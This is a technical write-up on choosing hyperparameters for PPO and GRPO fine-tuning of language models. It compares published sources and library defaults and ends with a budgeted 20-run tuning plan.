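### Why sources disagree about which setting matters most

| Source | Algorithm and reward | Model | Most important | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singhal and colleagues | PPO, learned | 7B with LoRA | β and batch size | A remark in an appendix |
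| Verma | GRPO and variants, verifiable | 4B to 32B | Learning-rate schedule and clip range | One author's record of his runs |
| Zheng, Dou and colleagues | PPO, learned | 7B | KL penalty, with normalized and clipped rewards | Training curves with and without each technique |

Zheng, Dou and colleagues have the best evidence of the three, although they ran their comparisons on a subset of the data and did not train to the best result. They found that dividing rewards by a running standard deviation did not help by itself. Normalizing and clipping rewards stabilized training for a while, but only a KL or entropy penalty did so over long runs.

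Singhal and colleagues also tested reward scaling, but simulated judges preferred the resulting policy to ordinary PPO in only 49%, 46% and 41% of comparisons on their three datasets. On WebGPT, scaling gave an average length of 128 tokens and a reward of −0.05, almost the same as tripling β did. This would make sense if the reward model's scores had a standard deviation well above 1, because dividing rewards by it would strengthen the KL penalty relative to the reward. Advice about reward scaling is therefore partly advice about β, since both change the ratio of reward to β.

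Standardizing advantages in GRPO cancels the reward scale, which helps explain why Verma's ranking omits it. The KL penalty is also less necessary when a program checks the answers, but Verma still recommends a β of at least 0.001 and blames lower values for drift that raises reward and lowers held-out scores after 100 to 300 steps. Many GRPO runs work without any penalty, so the warning is useful but the minimum doesn't apply to every run.

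Verma ranks the clip range highly partly because his runs included GSPO, which needs a far smaller range than GRPO, and a mixture-of-experts model, whose token ratios are less steady. In Gan and colleagues' GRPO runs on a small dense model, the clip range barely mattered.

Verma attributes an immediate numerical failure in GSPO to a clip range of 0.2 instead of about 0.0003, a diagnosis that needs checking. On the first optimizer step after sampling, every ratio should be close to 1, so both clip ranges give the same gradient. Something else, such as a mismatch between the sampling and training software, probably contributed.

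Batch size may have mattered in Singhal and colleagues' runs because they used only 64 responses, while 512 is common in other PPO work. Neither PPO ranking includes the learning rate, but InstructGPT's scan shows that it matters for PPO too. Gan and colleagues' runs with warmup and decay lend some support to Verma's emphasis on the schedule.

### Library defaults

Many runs use the training library's default values. The table compares TRL's GRPO defaults with those in verl's *Config Explanation*, which describes a shared configuration for PPO and GRPO.

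| Setting | TRL, GRPO | verl |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | $10^{-6}$, linear decay | $10^{-6}$, constant |
| β | 0 | Loss penalty off; 0.001 if turned on |
| Clip range | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Passes over each batch | 1 | 1 |
| Optimizer steps per batch | 1 | 4 (1,024 responses in minibatches of 256) |
| Responses per prompt | 8 | 1 |
| Longest response | 256 tokens | 512 tokens |
| Temperature | 1.0 | 1.0 |

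TRL's and verl's defaults differ more than they appear to. TRL's learning rate falls to zero, so its average is half of verl's. The clip range has no effect at TRL's defaults, but in verl it can affect three of the four steps. Both libraries' length caps are short for reasoning, and TRL's cap cut off most responses in *Inference for Reasoning Models*.

Defaults also differ between versions and projects. The published settings, for example, include two different "default" OpenRLHF configurations. A project that relies on defaults should therefore publish the actual values.

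Copying a value from one algorithm to another can fail in several ways:

- **PPO to GRPO.** verl's default of one response per prompt works for PPO, but under GRPO it makes every advantage zero.
- **Verifiable to learned rewards.** A β of zero is reasonable with an answer checker and risky with a reward model. Even turning on verl's penalty in the reward gives an initial coefficient of 0.001, a fiftieth of the value that Huang and colleagues used for summarization.
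- **GRPO to GSPO.** In TRL, a single option switches from token ratios to whole-response ratios, but the clip range stays at 0.2 unless the developer changes it too.
- **DAPO to CISPO.** Hugging Face recommends 0.28 for DAPO's upper clip limit and 5.0 for CISPO's cap, and TRL uses the same option for both. Keeping 0.28 for CISPO would cap the weight of nearly every token at 0.28, including tokens whose probability has not changed.
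- **One GRPO library to another.** EasyDeL, a smaller library, has a default β of 0.04, the DeepSeekMath value. That was clearly too high for the 1.5-billion-parameter model in *Comparative Analysis*, which used much smaller groups.

Example configurations are even less reliable as starting points. A Hugging Face example for long reasoning uses a learning rate of $4\times10^{-5}$, forty times TRL's default, with 16 responses per prompt. Another, from Hugging Face's course, uses $10^{-5}$, ten times the default, with four. NVIDIA's *nemo rl configuration* trains a 9-billion-parameter model at $5\times10^{-6}$ on 16 responses per step, but for only ten steps. That run shows that the software works but provides little evidence about the learning rate.

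### A plan for 20 runs

Singhal and colleagues' setup is a good starting point for training a 7-billion-parameter model with PPO, LoRA and a learned reward. It uses 64 responses per step for 200 steps. They tried runs of up to 400 steps and generally saw no improvement, so 200 steps can be treated as a full-length run.

Before training, the developer samples 500 responses from the supervised model to check their lengths and reward model scores. A reasonable starting β is the standard deviation of the scores divided by 30, which matches the penalty strength in the published summarization runs. With a standard deviation of 1.2, β would be 0.04.

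| Stage | Runs | What varies |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 4 | $10^{-6}$, $3\times10^{-6}$, $10^{-5}$ and $3\times10^{-5}$ at the starting β |
| β | 4 | A third and three times the starting β, at the highest stable learning rate and the next one down |
| Batch size | 2 | 128 responses for 100 steps, at the best learning rate so far and at 1.4 times that rate |
| Repeated seeds | 9 | Three new seeds for each of three settings |
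| Reserve | 1 | A value beyond the range if the best one lies at its edge, or a replacement for a crashed run |

The reward model, prompts, length cap, clip range, number of passes, temperature, LoRA rank and learning-rate schedule stay fixed. There is little evidence that small changes to the clip range matter much for PPO with a learned reward. Changing the length cap would change which responses the reward model scores. The first three stages use one seed, so that every run with the same batch size starts from the same prompts.

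An independent judge, not the reward model, should compare each run's responses with the supervised model's. If two settings perform too similarly to separate, practitioners should choose the one with the lower KL divergence.

The nine repeated runs use three new seeds for each of the two best settings and the published starting configuration. Only the new seeds are used to judge whether tuning improved on the starting configuration. With three seeds per setting, this comparison can reliably detect only a gap larger than about twice the standard deviation across seeds. If the gap is smaller, the developer should keep the published configuration.

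The plan would take 640 GPU-hours if each run took 32, as Singhal and colleagues' runs did. Their 12 GPUs could handle six runs at a time and finish in five rounds of 16 hours, or a little over three days. Judging 500 responses from each run would add about \$350 at the prices they paid.

A developer can stop a run early if its responses become gibberish or if the judge rates them below the supervised model's at two consecutive checks. High KL divergence alone is not enough reason to stop, because it often fell later in Singhal and colleagues' runs. If all four learning rates either cause collapse or leave quality unchanged, the developer should recheck the reward model and the data before using the remaining runs. If the β runs all score about the same, the developer can skip the batch stage and use those two runs for more seeds.

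For GRPO with an answer checker, the learning-rate stage would use β = 0 and eight responses per prompt. The next stage would need only two new runs, at β = 0.001 with the two best learning rates. The two runs saved could test a longer response cap if more than a few percent of responses reach the current cap.
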